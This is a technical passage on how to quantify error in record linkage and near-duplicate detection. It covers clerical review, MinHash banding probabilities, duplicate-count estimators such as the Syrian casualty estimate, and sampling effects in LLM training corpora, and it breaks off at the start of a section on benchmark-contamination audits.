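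Hu and Reiter also used real incomes from the Bank of Italy's household survey. They took 1,591 households from 1995 and 1,582 from 1998, with 760 households in both samples, and gave them names and birth dates from a standard synthetic test file. They then estimated how closely income in 1998 followed income in 1995. With the true links, the coefficient was 0.70.

Without names, the model made an average of 780 household links, of which only 465 were correct. The coefficient fell to 0.26, with a 90% interval of 0.19 to 0.34. The correction for false links, which used 50 known matches, brought it back to 0.71. With names, 758 of 775 links were correct and the uncorrected coefficient was 0.67. Here the correction made the estimate worse, raising it to 0.76 with an interval of 0.72 to 0.80.

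The number of links was almost equally accurate with and without names, at 775 and 780 respectively, compared with a true total of 760. Without names, the model made 315 false links and missed 295 true ones, so the errors nearly cancelled. Those linked data were useless for the uncorrected regression but gave a total within 3% of the truth. An auditor can't rely on such cancellation without separate evidence that precision and recall are about equal.

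### What clerical review can and can't correct

Clerks can provide that evidence, and their findings can also correct a bias that all the posterior draws share. In the California registers, two randomly chosen voters belonged to different parties about half the time, so false links made people seem more likely to switch. If *F* is the share of false links and *S* is the observed switching rate, McVeigh and colleagues estimate the true rate as

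(*S* − 0.5*F*)/(1 − *F*).

For example, if 20% of linked voters appear to have switched and 11% of the links are false, the corrected rate is about 16%. This assumes false links are random, which McVeigh and colleagues consider an oversimplification.

A few confirmed matches can greatly improve estimates from a method that can use them. In one of Hu and Reiter's simulations with a weak relationship, five known matches among 500 records halved both the typical error of their corrected estimate and the width of its interval. Known matches did not help when Hu and Reiter used the linkages directly. In the hardest case, coverage stayed below 40% even when they fixed known links for 10% of the records in one file.

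Clerks can't resolve every pair of records. The California reviewer left 49 of the 800 pairs undecided, and 45 of those involved people whose address seemed to have changed. Among all apparent movers, the Bayesian model's false-link rate was 6% if the undecided pairs are excluded and 17% if they are all counted as false links. How the undecided pairs are treated adds more uncertainty than the sampling error in either figure.

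Clerks who review only declared links also learn nothing about missed matches. Methods that estimate the share of false links without clerks have the same limit. One such method, in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025), works with any linkage method. To estimate recall, clerks have to start from a random sample of all records, including unlinked ones, and search for each person's other records.

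Using existing identifiers as labels is cheaper, but the people who have them are often the easiest to link. Suppose 70% of true matches have labels, and a method finds 95% of these but only 70% of the rest. Its measured recall is 95%, but its recall over the whole file is 87.5%. In the coverage survey of the town of 100,000, a statistician who corrected for 95% recall would still estimate a population of about 108,600. The census would seem to have missed 13,600 people instead of 5,000. A larger labelled sample of the same kind would estimate the 95% more precisely but would not correct the error in the population estimate.

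## How training text is deduplicated, and where it differs from linking records

Web pages don't carry identity numbers, so teams that remove duplicates from training data have to compare the pages' wording. Most use a procedure based on MinHash, which replaces each page with a short list of numbers. It reliably finds pages that are almost identical but is less reliable for pages that are only fairly similar. The number of duplicates it finds also depends on choices that don't arise when linking census records.

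### From pages to clusters

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined seven public collections of Arabic web text, which held 283 million documents after quality filtering. They then removed near-duplicates in six steps:

1. List every run of five consecutive characters in each document. The phrase "the web" contains three: "the w", "he we" and "e web".
2. Apply 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a random-looking number. Keep only the smallest number from each function. These 112 numbers are the document's signature.
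3. Split the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
4. Count how many of the 112 numbers agree for each candidate pair. If the share is at least 0.8, link the two documents.
5. Put all documents that are joined by any chain of links into one cluster, called a connected component.
6. Keep the first document processed in each cluster and delete the others.

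This left 179 million documents, 37% fewer than before.

The two news pages in the opening example share 380 of their 440 distinct runs. A hash function gives each run a number, which puts all 440 in a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. The pages have the same smallest number when the first run is one they share, which has a probability of 380/440, or 0.86. This probability equals the pages' Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching numbers in their signatures estimates that similarity.

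The estimate has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*), where *s* is the true similarity and *k* is the number of hash functions. With 112 functions and a similarity of 0.8, this is about 0.04. The pipeline therefore links about half of the pairs with a true similarity of 0.8 and about one in ten of those at 0.75. Teams can avoid this error by calculating the exact similarity of each candidate pair, as Dahir (2026) did in *SomaliWeb v1*, a corpus of Somali text.

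### Which pairs the search finds

The Arabic documents form about 40 quadrillion pairs, so the pipeline relies on banding to choose which ones to compare. Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, derive the probability that a pair becomes a candidate. If two documents have similarity *s*, one number in their signatures agrees with probability *s*, and all *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s*ʳ. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − *s*ʳ, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ. The probability that at least one band matches is

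1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

With 14 bands of 8 numbers, each band matches for a pair with similarity 0.8 with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. The probability that none of the 14 bands match is 0.832¹⁴, or about 0.08, so the search returns about 92% of such pairs as candidates.

| Similarity | Probability of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% |

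Blocking by postcode usually loses an unknown number of matches. With banding, analysts know how likely it is to miss a pair at each level of similarity, so they can correct a count for missed pairs.

The formula holds only if the software compares every candidate pair. Son, Kim and Lee (2025) point out in *SEDD* that two existing tools, including NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, take one document from each group that shares a matching band and compare only that document with the rest of the group. If two nearly identical pages both differ from that document, only a match in another band can link them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model, describes searching 32 parts of the corpus separately, which misses any copy whose original is in another part.

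### Checks on real corpora

Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, ran two tools on the same 5.8 million Armenian news articles. Both used 14 bands of 8 hashes, but their own tool compared runs of five words, while NeMo Curator compared runs of 30 characters. Their tool flagged 22.4% of the articles for removal and NeMo Curator flagged 23.5%, a difference of about 64,000 articles. On a sample of 100,000, the tools made the same decision about 99.2% of articles, but NeMo Curator reproduced only 71.9% of the other tool's clusters exactly.

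The 99.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because few articles in a small sample have a duplicate in the same sample. In a separate 1% sample of 57,801 articles, a third tool found 449 duplicates, or 0.8%. If both samples were random, about 1.3% of the 100,000 articles in the larger one would be duplicates. A tool that flagged nothing would then give the same result as a perfect one on about 98.7% of articles.

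Most of the disagreement was over moderately similar articles. The clusters that both tools found had a median similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for those that only one found. At a similarity of 0.62, the search has about a 27% chance of proposing a pair, so one tool will often find a pair that the other misses.

Son and colleagues tested their own tool, also called SEDD, against an exhaustive search that compared the MinHash signatures of every pair. They call the exhaustive result a "pseudo-ground truth", since nobody has labelled the real duplicates in collections of this size. Of a million news articles, the exhaustive search flagged 289,229 and SEDD flagged 283,264; both flagged 281,355. Judged against the exhaustive search, SEDD had a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 97.3%, and its total was 2% too low. Because both searches used MinHash and the same threshold, the comparison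 shows how closely SEDD approximates a full search, but not whether the flagged articles are duplicates in a useful sense.

Two tools can also flag nearly the same number of duplicates but not the same documents. On 30 million news articles, SEDD flagged 5,426,172 near-duplicates and NeMo Curator flagged 5,426,170, but each flagged about 96,000 articles that the other did not. On 365 million web pages, the totals were further apart, at 27.2 million for SEDD and 25.3 million for NeMo Curator.

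Human reviewers can check the clusters. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) used a different hashing method to look for near-identical texts among a million volumes from Harvard Library. They reviewed 100 random clusters and found 97% accurate (95% interval roughly 92% to 99%). Like a clerical review of declared links only, this measures precision but not how many matches the search missed.

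A low duplicate rate can therefore mean a limited search. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found that near-duplicates made up only 0.225% of a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918, and calls this a lower bound for three reasons:

- A clean transcription and a scan of the same book share few runs of words, because the scan has recognition errors and older spelling. If software misreads one word in ten at random, only 59% of five-word runs survive, and the similarity falls to about 0.42.
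- Kocur used 8 bands of 8, which propose only 77% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8.
- The search ignores partial copies. After deduplication, Kocur found that 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for evaluation, about 6%, were at least half contained in the training text.

Even exact copies can remain in published data. Dahir examined the "cleaned" Somali release of HPLT v2, a large multilingual collection, and found that, ignoring case and spacing, 17.3% of its documents were exact duplicates. Of the remaining documents, 10.7% were near-duplicates.

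### What counts as a duplicate

Two census records either describe the same person or they don't, even if nobody can find out which. Whether two similar web pages are duplicates depends on how "duplicate" is defined. Two 400-word pages that are identical except for ten scattered words have a similarity of 0.78 comparing runs of five words and 0.86 comparing runs of three. With the same threshold of 0.8, they are duplicates under Dahir's three-word rule but not under Kocur's five-word rule.

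The search settings can also be part of the definition. *PUFFER* (2026), a paper on deduplicating growing collections, treats the choice of runs, the signature size, the bands and the handling of hash collisions as jointly defining the rule. In *UltraData-Code* (2026), a code dataset, two files are linked if they match in at least one, two or three of 17 bands, depending on the file type. Each band has 15 numbers, so two files with a similarity of 0.9 have a 98%, 89% or 71% chance of being linked, respectively.

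The right deduplication rule depends on what the data is for. Arakelyan and colleagues chose settings that target a similarity of about 0.72, because newspapers edit agency stories and a threshold of 0.8 would miss most reprints. Son and colleagues give an example of two duplicate stock-market articles, one about Synovis Life Technologies and one about Helen of Troy, that open with the same paragraph about profit margins. Deleting one makes sense for a team that wants less repetitive prose, but it could remove the only article about one company's margins.

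Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, looked for duplicates in ClimbMix, a training corpus of 553 million documents, so that they could credit search systems for finding any document with the right evidence. They did not delete the duplicates. An exact copy counted automatically, but a near-duplicate had to repeat the supporting quotation or pass a separate check.

| Source | Runs compared | Rule for linking | What happens to a cluster |
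|---|---|---|---|
| Alrashed and Orabona | 5 characters | Estimated similarity of 0.8 | Keep the first document |
| Kocur | 5 words | Similarity of 0.8 | Keep the longest document |
| Dahir | 3 words | Exact similarity of 0.8 | Keep the longest document |
| Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues | 5-item sequences | Similarity of 0.7 | Keep every document |
| *UltraData-Code* | 5 tokens | One to three matching bands | Keep half of the files |

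Under the last rule, a cluster of 100 near-identical files still has 50 after deduplication. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document per cluster but gives documents from larger clusters more weight, so developers can choose to repeat them in training. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it deduplicated its data even if the model is trained on many copies of a page.

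Once an auditor has defined a match, however, matches are easier to settle in text than in census records. Anyone with both pages can calculate their exact similarity, so the match probability for a compared pair is either zero or one, and no such pair has to remain in doubt like the two entries from El Salvador. The uncertainty in a total comes from pairs that nobody compared. A Bayesian model of spelling errors adds little to this. It could be more useful for judging whether two pages come from a common source, because their wording is only evidence of that.

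### Chains of similar pages

Two pages can each be very similar to a third page but less similar to each other, whereas two records that belong to the same person as a third record must belong to the same person as each other. Suppose page B has 1,000 distinct runs, page A lacks the last 200 of them, and page C lacks the first 200. A and C each have a similarity of 0.8 to B, but they share 600 of the 1,000 runs that appear in either, so their similarity is 0.6.

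Shenoy and colleagues show that it can't be lower than that. One minus the Jaccard similarity is a distance, and going from A to C directly can't be longer than going through B. This means that

similarity(A, C) ≥ similarity(A, B) + similarity(B, C) − 1.

Each further link at 0.8 lowers the guaranteed minimum similarity by 0.2, so it reaches zero after five links. For example, a blog's front page might show its latest 90 posts, and a crawler might save the page each time ten new posts have replaced the ten oldest. If the posts are distinct and equally long, successive versions have a similarity of about 0.8, because 80 of the 100 posts across the two versions appear in both. The first and tenth versions share no posts, but the pipeline would still put all ten versions in one cluster and delete nine of them.

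In a census, a cluster whose members look like different people is a sign of a wrong link. In text, every link can be correct and there may still be no single right way to divide the pages into clusters. The number of distinct pages among A, B and C depends on the rule:

- Connected components count one.
- If every pair in a cluster must have a similarity of at least 0.8, there are two.
- If a pipeline deletes each page that is too similar to one it has already kept, it keeps one page when it starts with B and two when it starts with A.

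A posterior for the number of distinct pages has no definite meaning until the auditor chooses one of these rules.

Other methods limit chaining. Shenoy and colleagues do not merge clusters if the result might contain a pair below a chosen similarity, but the outcome depends on the order in which documents arrive. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), a paper on linking people's records, describes a method that removes the weakest links until the two most different records in each cluster are similar enough.

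Chaining can also ruin record linkage when many of the original links are wrong. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports a dataset on which chaining reduced the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values joined unrelated records into huge clusters. In its tests, chaining was safe when the original links had a precision above 0.9 and produced huge clusters when precision was below 0.5.

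With a high threshold, text may be less prone to this. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, linked short passages in six collections of instructions and similar documents if their similarity was at least 0.85. The largest cluster in each collection held between 0.2% and 1.9% of the passages. In Doc2Dial, a collection of documents about government services, it held 1.3%. When they also linked all passages from the same document, the largest cluster grew to 98.8%, although neither type of link alone had produced a cluster above 1.6%. Same-document links help researchers keep related passages out of both training and test data, but they would make a count of duplicates meaningless. The largest of the six collections had only 236,000 passages, so these results may not extend to a web corpus with longer chains.

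### Large clusters and partial copies

Many text clusters are small enough to suit a microclustering prior. Dahir's near-duplicate clusters averaged 2.4 documents, and those in the Harvard collection averaged 2.3. But standard notices and spam can appear on any number of pages, so *Fine PT-PT Web* caps the weight of very large clusters. Some microclustering priors need a maximum cluster size, and the web has no obvious maximum.

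Large clusters also make linking errors less likely to cancel out in the total. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents has 5 million surplus copies, and 1 million of them are product pages from a single template. If a small change to the threshold removes the links between those pages, the estimated duplicate rate falls from 5% to 4%. An interval that treats the million linking decisions as independent would be far too narrow.

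Word runs can't replace the fields in a Fellegi–Sunter model because they overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. Changing one word alters up to five runs of five words. If two sites display the same 300-word privacy notice, they share 296 runs because of that one notice. A model that treated each run as independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 10, would multiply the odds of a match by 10²⁹⁶. An analyst could count the notice as one piece of evidence, but would first have to work out where the copied passage begins and ends.

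Latent-entity models such as d-blink assume that errors in different records arise independently, but web pages are often copied from other copies. If one site introduces an error into a news story and ten others copy that version, the model would wrongly treat the shared error as eleven independent errors.

Partial copying is harder to fit into a linkage model, because a record belongs to one person but a page can contain pieces of many others. If a page contains a whole article and is ten times as long, the article is 100% contained in the page, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1. A MinHash search with 14 bands of 8 hashes has about a one in seven million chance of selecting that pair for comparison. An auditor looking for quoted articles or test questions therefore needs a search based on containment or shared passages.

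### How much a long document reveals

Long documents have a large advantage over census records because they contain far more identifying information. We can measure this information in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability of a coincidental match. At the agreement rates used earlier, the probability that two strangers share a name, sex and full date of birth is about one in 2.9 billion, or 31 bits.

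The Armenian corpus allows a rough comparison. The best language model that Arakelyan and colleagues trained on it needed about 0.35 bits to predict each byte of unseen news articles. The median article has 944 characters, or roughly 1,750 bytes because most Armenian letters take up two bytes, so it contains about 600 bits of information. A better model would lower this estimate, but 80 bits would be enough to bring the expected number of chance matches below one, even among a trillion documents.

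Two long pages that are nearly identical almost certainly have a common source, such as an article or a template, so comparing long pages avoids the main cause of false links in a large census file. The same isn't true of very short documents. In ClimbMix, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found an exact duplicate for about 20% of documents with fewer than 32 tokens, compared with 0.3% of those with more than 16,384. Some short texts, such as "Page not found", are so common that an exact match is almost no evidence of copying.

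## Estimating the number of duplicates from a sample of pairs

MinHash with banding misses some duplicates, partly by chance, but an analyst who knows what share it finds can correct a count for the missed ones. Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts (2018) used this idea in *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to Syria* to estimate how many people were killed in the Syrian conflict. Their estimator is the closest existing link between record linkage and the hashing methods used to clean training text. It provides a standard error and doesn't need a model of how mistakes get into the records.

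### Records as points, matches as edges

Chen and colleagues treat each record as a point and draw an edge between two points if the records describe the same person. The number of people is then the number of separate groups of points.

Checking every possible pair would take too long, so Chen and colleagues use hashing to select a small set of pairs. A reviewer or a trained classifier then decides which of these pairs match. The estimator also depends on *p*, the probability that the hashing selects a true match. To estimate *p*, they take pairs that reviewers have already labelled as matches and calculate the share that the hashing selected.

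A person with two records appears as a pair with probability *p* and as two single records with probability 1 − *p*. A person with three records still appears as one group if the search finds at least two of the three edges, which has probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Working backwards from these probabilities gives the estimated number of people:

*n*₁ + *n*₂(2*p* − 1)/*p* + *n*₃(1 − 6*p*(1 − *p*)²)/(*p*²(3 − 2*p*)) + *n*₄₊

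Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of single records, pairs and triples that the search finds, and *n*₄₊ is the number of larger groups.

In the earlier file of 10,000 records, 8,000 people have one record and 1,000 have two. If *p* is 0.8, the search finds about 800 of the pairs and leaves 8,400 records that look single. Counting each found pair and each remaining record as one person gives 9,200 people. The estimator instead multiplies the 800 pairs by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, to get 600. Adding the 8,400 remaining records gives 9,000, the true number of people.

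The variance of the estimate is

*N*₂(1 − *p*)/*p* + *N*₃(1 − *p*)²(3*p*² − *p* + 1)/(*p*²(3 − 2*p*)),

where *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the true numbers of pairs and triples. In the example it is 250, so the standard deviation is about 16 people.

Selecting pairs completely at random would be far less accurate, because so few pairs match. The Syrian file has 354,996 records, or about 63 billion pairs. A random sample of 450,000 pairs would have about a 7 in a million chance of including any given match. If nobody has more than two records, the variance formula then gives a standard deviation of about 150,000 people, almost as large as the number of surplus records.

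Traditional blocking can't support this correction, because a fixed rule excludes the same pairs every time. It also misses many matches. *Blocking Methods Applied to Casualty Records from the Syrian Conflict* (Sadosky, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2015) found that it put the records in different blocks for about half of the matches reviewers had identified by hand, compared with under 1% for a hashing method. Later linkage steps can't recover matches lost at this stage, as *Probabilistic Blocking with An Application to the Syrian Conflict* (Steorts and Shrivastava, 2018) points out. The estimator can't recover them either, but it can estimate how many there are.

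### Counting deaths in Syria

The Syrian records came from four databases, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) labelled about 40,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, which was right on 99.9% of the labelled pairs held back for testing. Their hashing method selected 452,728 pairs in 127 seconds, while calculating the similarity of every pair would have taken about eight days. With *p* at about 0.83, they estimated 191,874 documented deaths, with a standard error of 1,772.

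HRDAG's analysts had counted 191,369, only 505 fewer, but the two totals describe different collections. HRDAG's count, reported in *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2014), started from 318,910 records in five sources. Chen and colleagues used only three of those sources. About 13,500 of the deaths in HRDAG's count appear only in the other two, the Syrian government and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights. For both totals to be right, the fourth database in the later study would have to add about 14,000 deaths that the three shared sources lack. That is possible, but the close agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

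The standard error is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. Their variance formula treats *p* as known and every label as correct. An estimate of 191,874 people leaves 163,122 surplus records, and even if all of them belonged to pairs, the formula would give a standard deviation of only about 183. The published standard error is almost ten times as large. In their tests on other files, the error bars show how much the results vary when the hash functions change. If the Syrian standard error measures the same thing, it leaves out error from the choice of labelled pairs and from the classifier.

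Either source of error could matter as much as the published standard error:

- If *p* were 0.82 instead of 0.83, the estimated number of deaths would fall by up to about 2,000. Chance variation in which matches reviewers happened to label would produce an error of this size if *p* came from about 1,400 matches.
- Chen and colleagues put the classifier's precision at 0.99. If 1% of the matches it declared were false, the estimate could be about 1,600 deaths too low, unless missed matches offset them.

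Their test on North Carolina voters provides a rough check of the formula, because the true number of people in that file, 255,447, is known. In a search with *p* between about 0.76 and 0.82, the estimate was off by 0.3%, or about 770 people. The formula gives a standard deviation of at most 150, so it greatly understated the uncertainty. The estimate was still useful, because the error was only about 1% of the roughly 68,600 surplus records.

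### When some duplicates are harder to find

The estimator needs only the average chance that a true match is selected, so the chance can vary between matches, at least when clusters are pairs. The labelled matches give the right average only if they are a random sample of all the true matches, a condition that is hard to meet for text.

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 duplicate pairs, half with a similarity of 0.9 and half with a similarity of 0.6. By the banding formula, a search with 14 bands of 8 finds 99.96% of the first half and 21% of the second, about 60,500 pairs in total. If all the labelled pairs have a similarity of 0.9, the estimate of *p* is almost exactly 1. The estimated total is then also about 60,500, with a standard error of about 5, which puts it nearly 8,000 standard errors below the true total.

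| Method | Estimated duplicate pairs | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| *p* from labelled pairs that are all easy | 60,500 | 5 |
| *p* from labelled pairs that are 80% easy | 71,900 | 120 |
| Two separate searches, compared by their overlap | 70,200 | 40 |
| *p* from a random sample of true duplicates | 100,000 | 260 |
| Each found pair weighted by its own chance of selection | 100,000 | 430 |

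Even with a random sample of labelled duplicates, the calculated standard error is too small because it treats *p* as exact. If *p* is estimated from 1,000 labelled pairs, the standard error is closer to 2,600.

Without labels, an analyst can estimate the total number of duplicate pairs from the overlap between two searches, as with a census and its follow-up survey. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) notes that this technique requires two blocking keys that are independent among the matches. Two searches with fresh hash functions are independent for any one pair, but they tend to miss the same difficult pairs. In the example, the two searches have about 52,200 pairs in common, which makes the search look much more thorough than it is.

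Dasylva and Goussanou (2022), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, developed a model that estimates how many matches blocking misses, without using labels. The model assumes that an agency is linking a file to a complete register and that neither contains duplicates, so it doesn't apply to a web corpus.

Labelled text duplicates are likely to be unrepresentative. If reviewers label only pairs that the search proposed, the search has found every labelled match, and *p* is 1 by construction. Researchers can also create duplicates. *LSHBloom* (2024), which presents a search method that uses less memory, tests it on documents that differ because of the software that extracted their text or because someone cut them short. These documents are useful for comparing search methods, but an auditor can't assume that the same *p* applies to edited news stories.

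The Syrian labels may have a similar weakness. Price and colleagues explain that HRDAG's reviewers first grouped records by governorate and year. In a second round, the reviewers looked for matches across those groups, but matches with conflicting dates or places were probably still harder to find. The hashing also misses such pairs more often. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, it selects 99.8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.95 but only 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7. If the true average were 0.78 instead of 0.83, the estimate would fall by up to about 10,000 deaths.

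Some text duplicates have almost no chance of selection, such as the clean transcriptions and scans of the same work that Kocur describes. If none of these duplicates appear among the found pairs or the labels, no correction factor can estimate how many there are.

### Clusters of four or more

In their estimator, Chen and colleagues assume that the search never splits a cluster of four or more records, because the exact calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger clusters. They argue that most people in such files have no more than three or four records, and that a larger cluster has so many edges that it will almost certainly stay connected when *p* is high. At their value of 0.83, a person's four records stay connected about 98% of the time if the edges are found independently.

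Kocur's Polish corpus fits the first part of this argument. It had 411 clusters, and keeping one document from each deleted only 418 documents, so at least 404 of the clusters were pairs. But other text collections are very different. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a MinHash search reduced FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, or 16% of the original. At least a third would have remained if no cluster had more than three documents and the documents in each cluster were equally long.

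Large clusters of nearly identical pages will usually stay whole, because the search finds almost every edge in them. Chains of partly similar pages break more easily. In the earlier example of ten successive versions of a blog's front page, only neighboring versions have a similarity of at least 0.8, so the cluster has nine edges instead of the 45 it would have if all the versions matched. The search finds each edge with a probability of about 92%, but all nine with a probability of only about 49%. One missing edge splits the chain, whereas a person's ten records would be connected in many ways. The estimator would treat a piece of four or more pages as a complete cluster, so it could count a chain that broke in the middle as two distinct pages.

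An auditor can check whether large clusters are common if the developer keeps a record of them. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* lets users keep all the documents and label each with its cluster's ID and size. But these sizes come from the duplicate search itself, so they will be too small wherever the search has split a cluster.

### What a random sample of documents keeps

Auditors who can't search a whole corpus may take a random sample of its documents instead. To estimate contamination, they compare the sample with the complete benchmark, so any sampled document that matches a benchmark question still has its match. A 1% sample keeps about 1% of these matches, and multiplying by 100 gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

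A sample reveals a duplicate pair within the corpus only if it includes both documents. A 1% sample includes both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Suppose a million documents include 100,000 duplicate pairs and no larger clusters, so 10% of the documents are surplus copies. The sample will have 10,000 documents but only about ten duplicate pairs, for an apparent duplicate rate of about 0.1%. The auditor can multiply the ten pairs by 10,000 to estimate the total, but random variation in a count of ten makes the standard error about 32% of the estimate.

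*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a simulated collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document is unique. Even in a sample of 100 billion tokens, most distinct documents appear only once. If we count every copy after the first as a duplicate, random sampling implies that about 21% of the documents in the larger sample are duplicates, compared with 99% in the full collection.

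In the Armenian news corpus, the full search by Arakelyan and colleagues removed 22.4% of the articles, but a 1% sample contained only 0.8% duplicates. If the sample was random and all the duplicates were in pairs, the sample's rate should have been about 0.22%. Larger clusters lose fewer of their duplicates in sampling, because any two of their members are enough to produce one. The gap would fit equal-sized clusters of about seven articles. An auditor who scaled up the sample as if every cluster were a pair would estimate that 78% of the corpus was surplus.

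Using a rate from a similar collection isn't safe either. When Arakelyan and colleagues applied the same procedure to Russian text gathered by the same crawler, it removed only 0.9% of the documents.

Splitting a corpus into parts and searching each part separately for duplicates, as *Olmo 3* did, has much the same effect as sampling. If *Olmo 3* assigned its 12.7 billion documents to the 32 parts at random, the two members of a duplicate pair had only a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part. A corpus made up entirely of such pairs would then have lost at most 1.6% of its documents. The search removed 24%, so either large clusters of duplicates were common or the assignment wasn't random.

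Auditors can avoid this loss by sampling documents but searching the whole corpus for copies of each one, as ONS planned to do with census records. They can then estimate the number of distinct items by multiplying the size of the corpus by the average of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of documents in a sampled document's cluster, including itself. For example, among 1,000 sampled documents, 800 might have no copies, 150 might have one copy each and 50 might have four. The average of 1/*k* is then (800 + 150/2 + 50/5)/1,000 = 0.885, so about 88.5% of the corpus is distinct, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 90%.

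Chen and colleagues tested older methods that also start from randomly chosen records and found them much less accurate for the same number of comparisons. Without an index, finding one record's copies in the Syrian file takes 354,995 comparisons, so their limit of about 450,000 would cover only one record completely. With a hash index, each search takes far fewer comparisons but misses some copies, so the clusters look too small and the estimated number of distinct documents is too high.

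### Labelling by similarity

A better way to count duplicate pairs is to correct for missed pairs separately at each level of similarity. The auditor calculates the exact similarity of every pair the search proposes, sorts the pairs into narrow bands of similarity, and has reviewers label a random sample from each band. The estimated total is the sum over the bands of

*C* × *d*/*P*,

where *C* is the number of proposed pairs in the band, *d* is the share of labelled pairs that are duplicates, and *P* is the search's probability of proposing a pair with that similarity. The labelled pairs no longer have to represent all duplicates, because the banding formula gives *P* directly. If the auditor defines a duplicate purely by its similarity, reviewers don't have to label anything.

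Suppose the corpus with duplicates at two levels of similarity also has many unrelated pages that share a template. The search proposes 52,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.9, of which 96% are duplicates, and 105,600 with a similarity of 0.6, of which 10% are duplicates. Each proposed pair at 0.6 represents about 4.7 pairs in the corpus. If reviewers label 400 proposed pairs at each similarity, the estimated total is about 100,000 duplicate pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 85,000 to 115,000. Labeling takes about 27 hours at two minutes a pair.

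Almost all the uncertainty comes from the lower band, whose standard error is 7,500, compared with 500 for the upper band. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 labels in the lower band, or another 40 hours. Language models could label pairs faster, but the auditor would have to measure their errors too.

Bayesian statistics can provide the interval without a full linkage model. If reviewers find 40 duplicates among 400 pairs in the lower band, a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval of about 7% to 13% for the share of duplicates, or between 37,000 and 67,000 duplicate pairs in the corpus. The interval would need to be wider if many of the pairs came from a few templates, because a single template with 1,000 pages produces 499,500 pairs. The auditor could reduce this problem by sampling clusters or documents first and then pairs.

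Less similar duplicates are harder to count accurately. At a similarity of 0.4, the search returns only 0.9% of pairs, so each returned pair represents about 110 in the corpus, and a few mistaken labels can change the estimated total substantially. A search with shorter bands would find more of these pairs but also return many more unrelated ones for reviewers to read.

Lee, Ng and Shim (2011), in *Similarity Join Size Estimation using Locality Sensitive Hashing*, divided pairs in a similar way to estimate how many exceed a given similarity. They sampled separately from pairs that share a hash value and pairs that don't. In a collection of about 800,000 bibliographic records, the results depended heavily on the similarity threshold, which they measured with cosine similarity instead of Jaccard:

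| Minimum similarity | Share of qualifying pairs with the same hash value | Qualifying pairs among those with different hash values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | about 1 in 77 million |
| 0.7 | 21% | about 1 in 3.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | about 1 in 31,000 |

A computer can calculate enough similarities to find such rare pairs, but reviewers can't read enough text. At a threshold of 0.7, they would have to read about 3.6 million pairs with different hash values to expect one that qualifies. If they read 1,000 random pairs and found no duplicates, the 95% upper bound on the share of duplicates would be 0.3%, which allows for 1.5 billion duplicate pairs in a corpus of a million documents. Labelling by similarity can therefore correct for duplicates that the search sometimes finds, but not for those it almost never finds.

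### Direct applications to training text

No published study appears to have fitted a Bayesian record linkage model to a language model's training corpus. The nearest work is on image collections. *VL-Dedup* (2026) treats removing duplicate image-caption pairs as an entity resolution problem. It groups records that show the same visual entity, but keeps captions that add different facts and flags those that don't match their image. It evaluates the links, the clusters, and how well the retained records represent the deleted ones, but doesn't test an interval for the number of distinct entities.

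Recent Bayesian methods, including the model by Kim and colleagues, are still designed for records with separate fields. The largest file that Marchant and colleagues linked with d-blink had about a million records, while the MinHash stage for Olmo 3 started with more than 10,000 times as many documents. Researchers could test a linkage model directly by planting copies with known edits in a much smaller corpus. They could then count how often the model's intervals, and those from labelling by similarity, contain the true number of duplicates.

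## Searching open training corpora for benchmark questions

When a developer publishes its training data, auditors can search it for benchmark questions and count how many have a duplicate. Most audits now use a language model to identify the duplicates, and its errors can change the audit's conclusion.

### Exact matches

The simplest search looks for a question's own wording. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website that accompanies a search index called Infini-gram mini, covers 24 benchmarks and eight collections of text. It lists the percentage of each benchmark's entries that exact matching finds in each collection. Five of the benchmarks show how much the results vary:

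| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Six web crawls from 2025, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2% | 28.4% | 9.0% to 13.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% to 74.2% |
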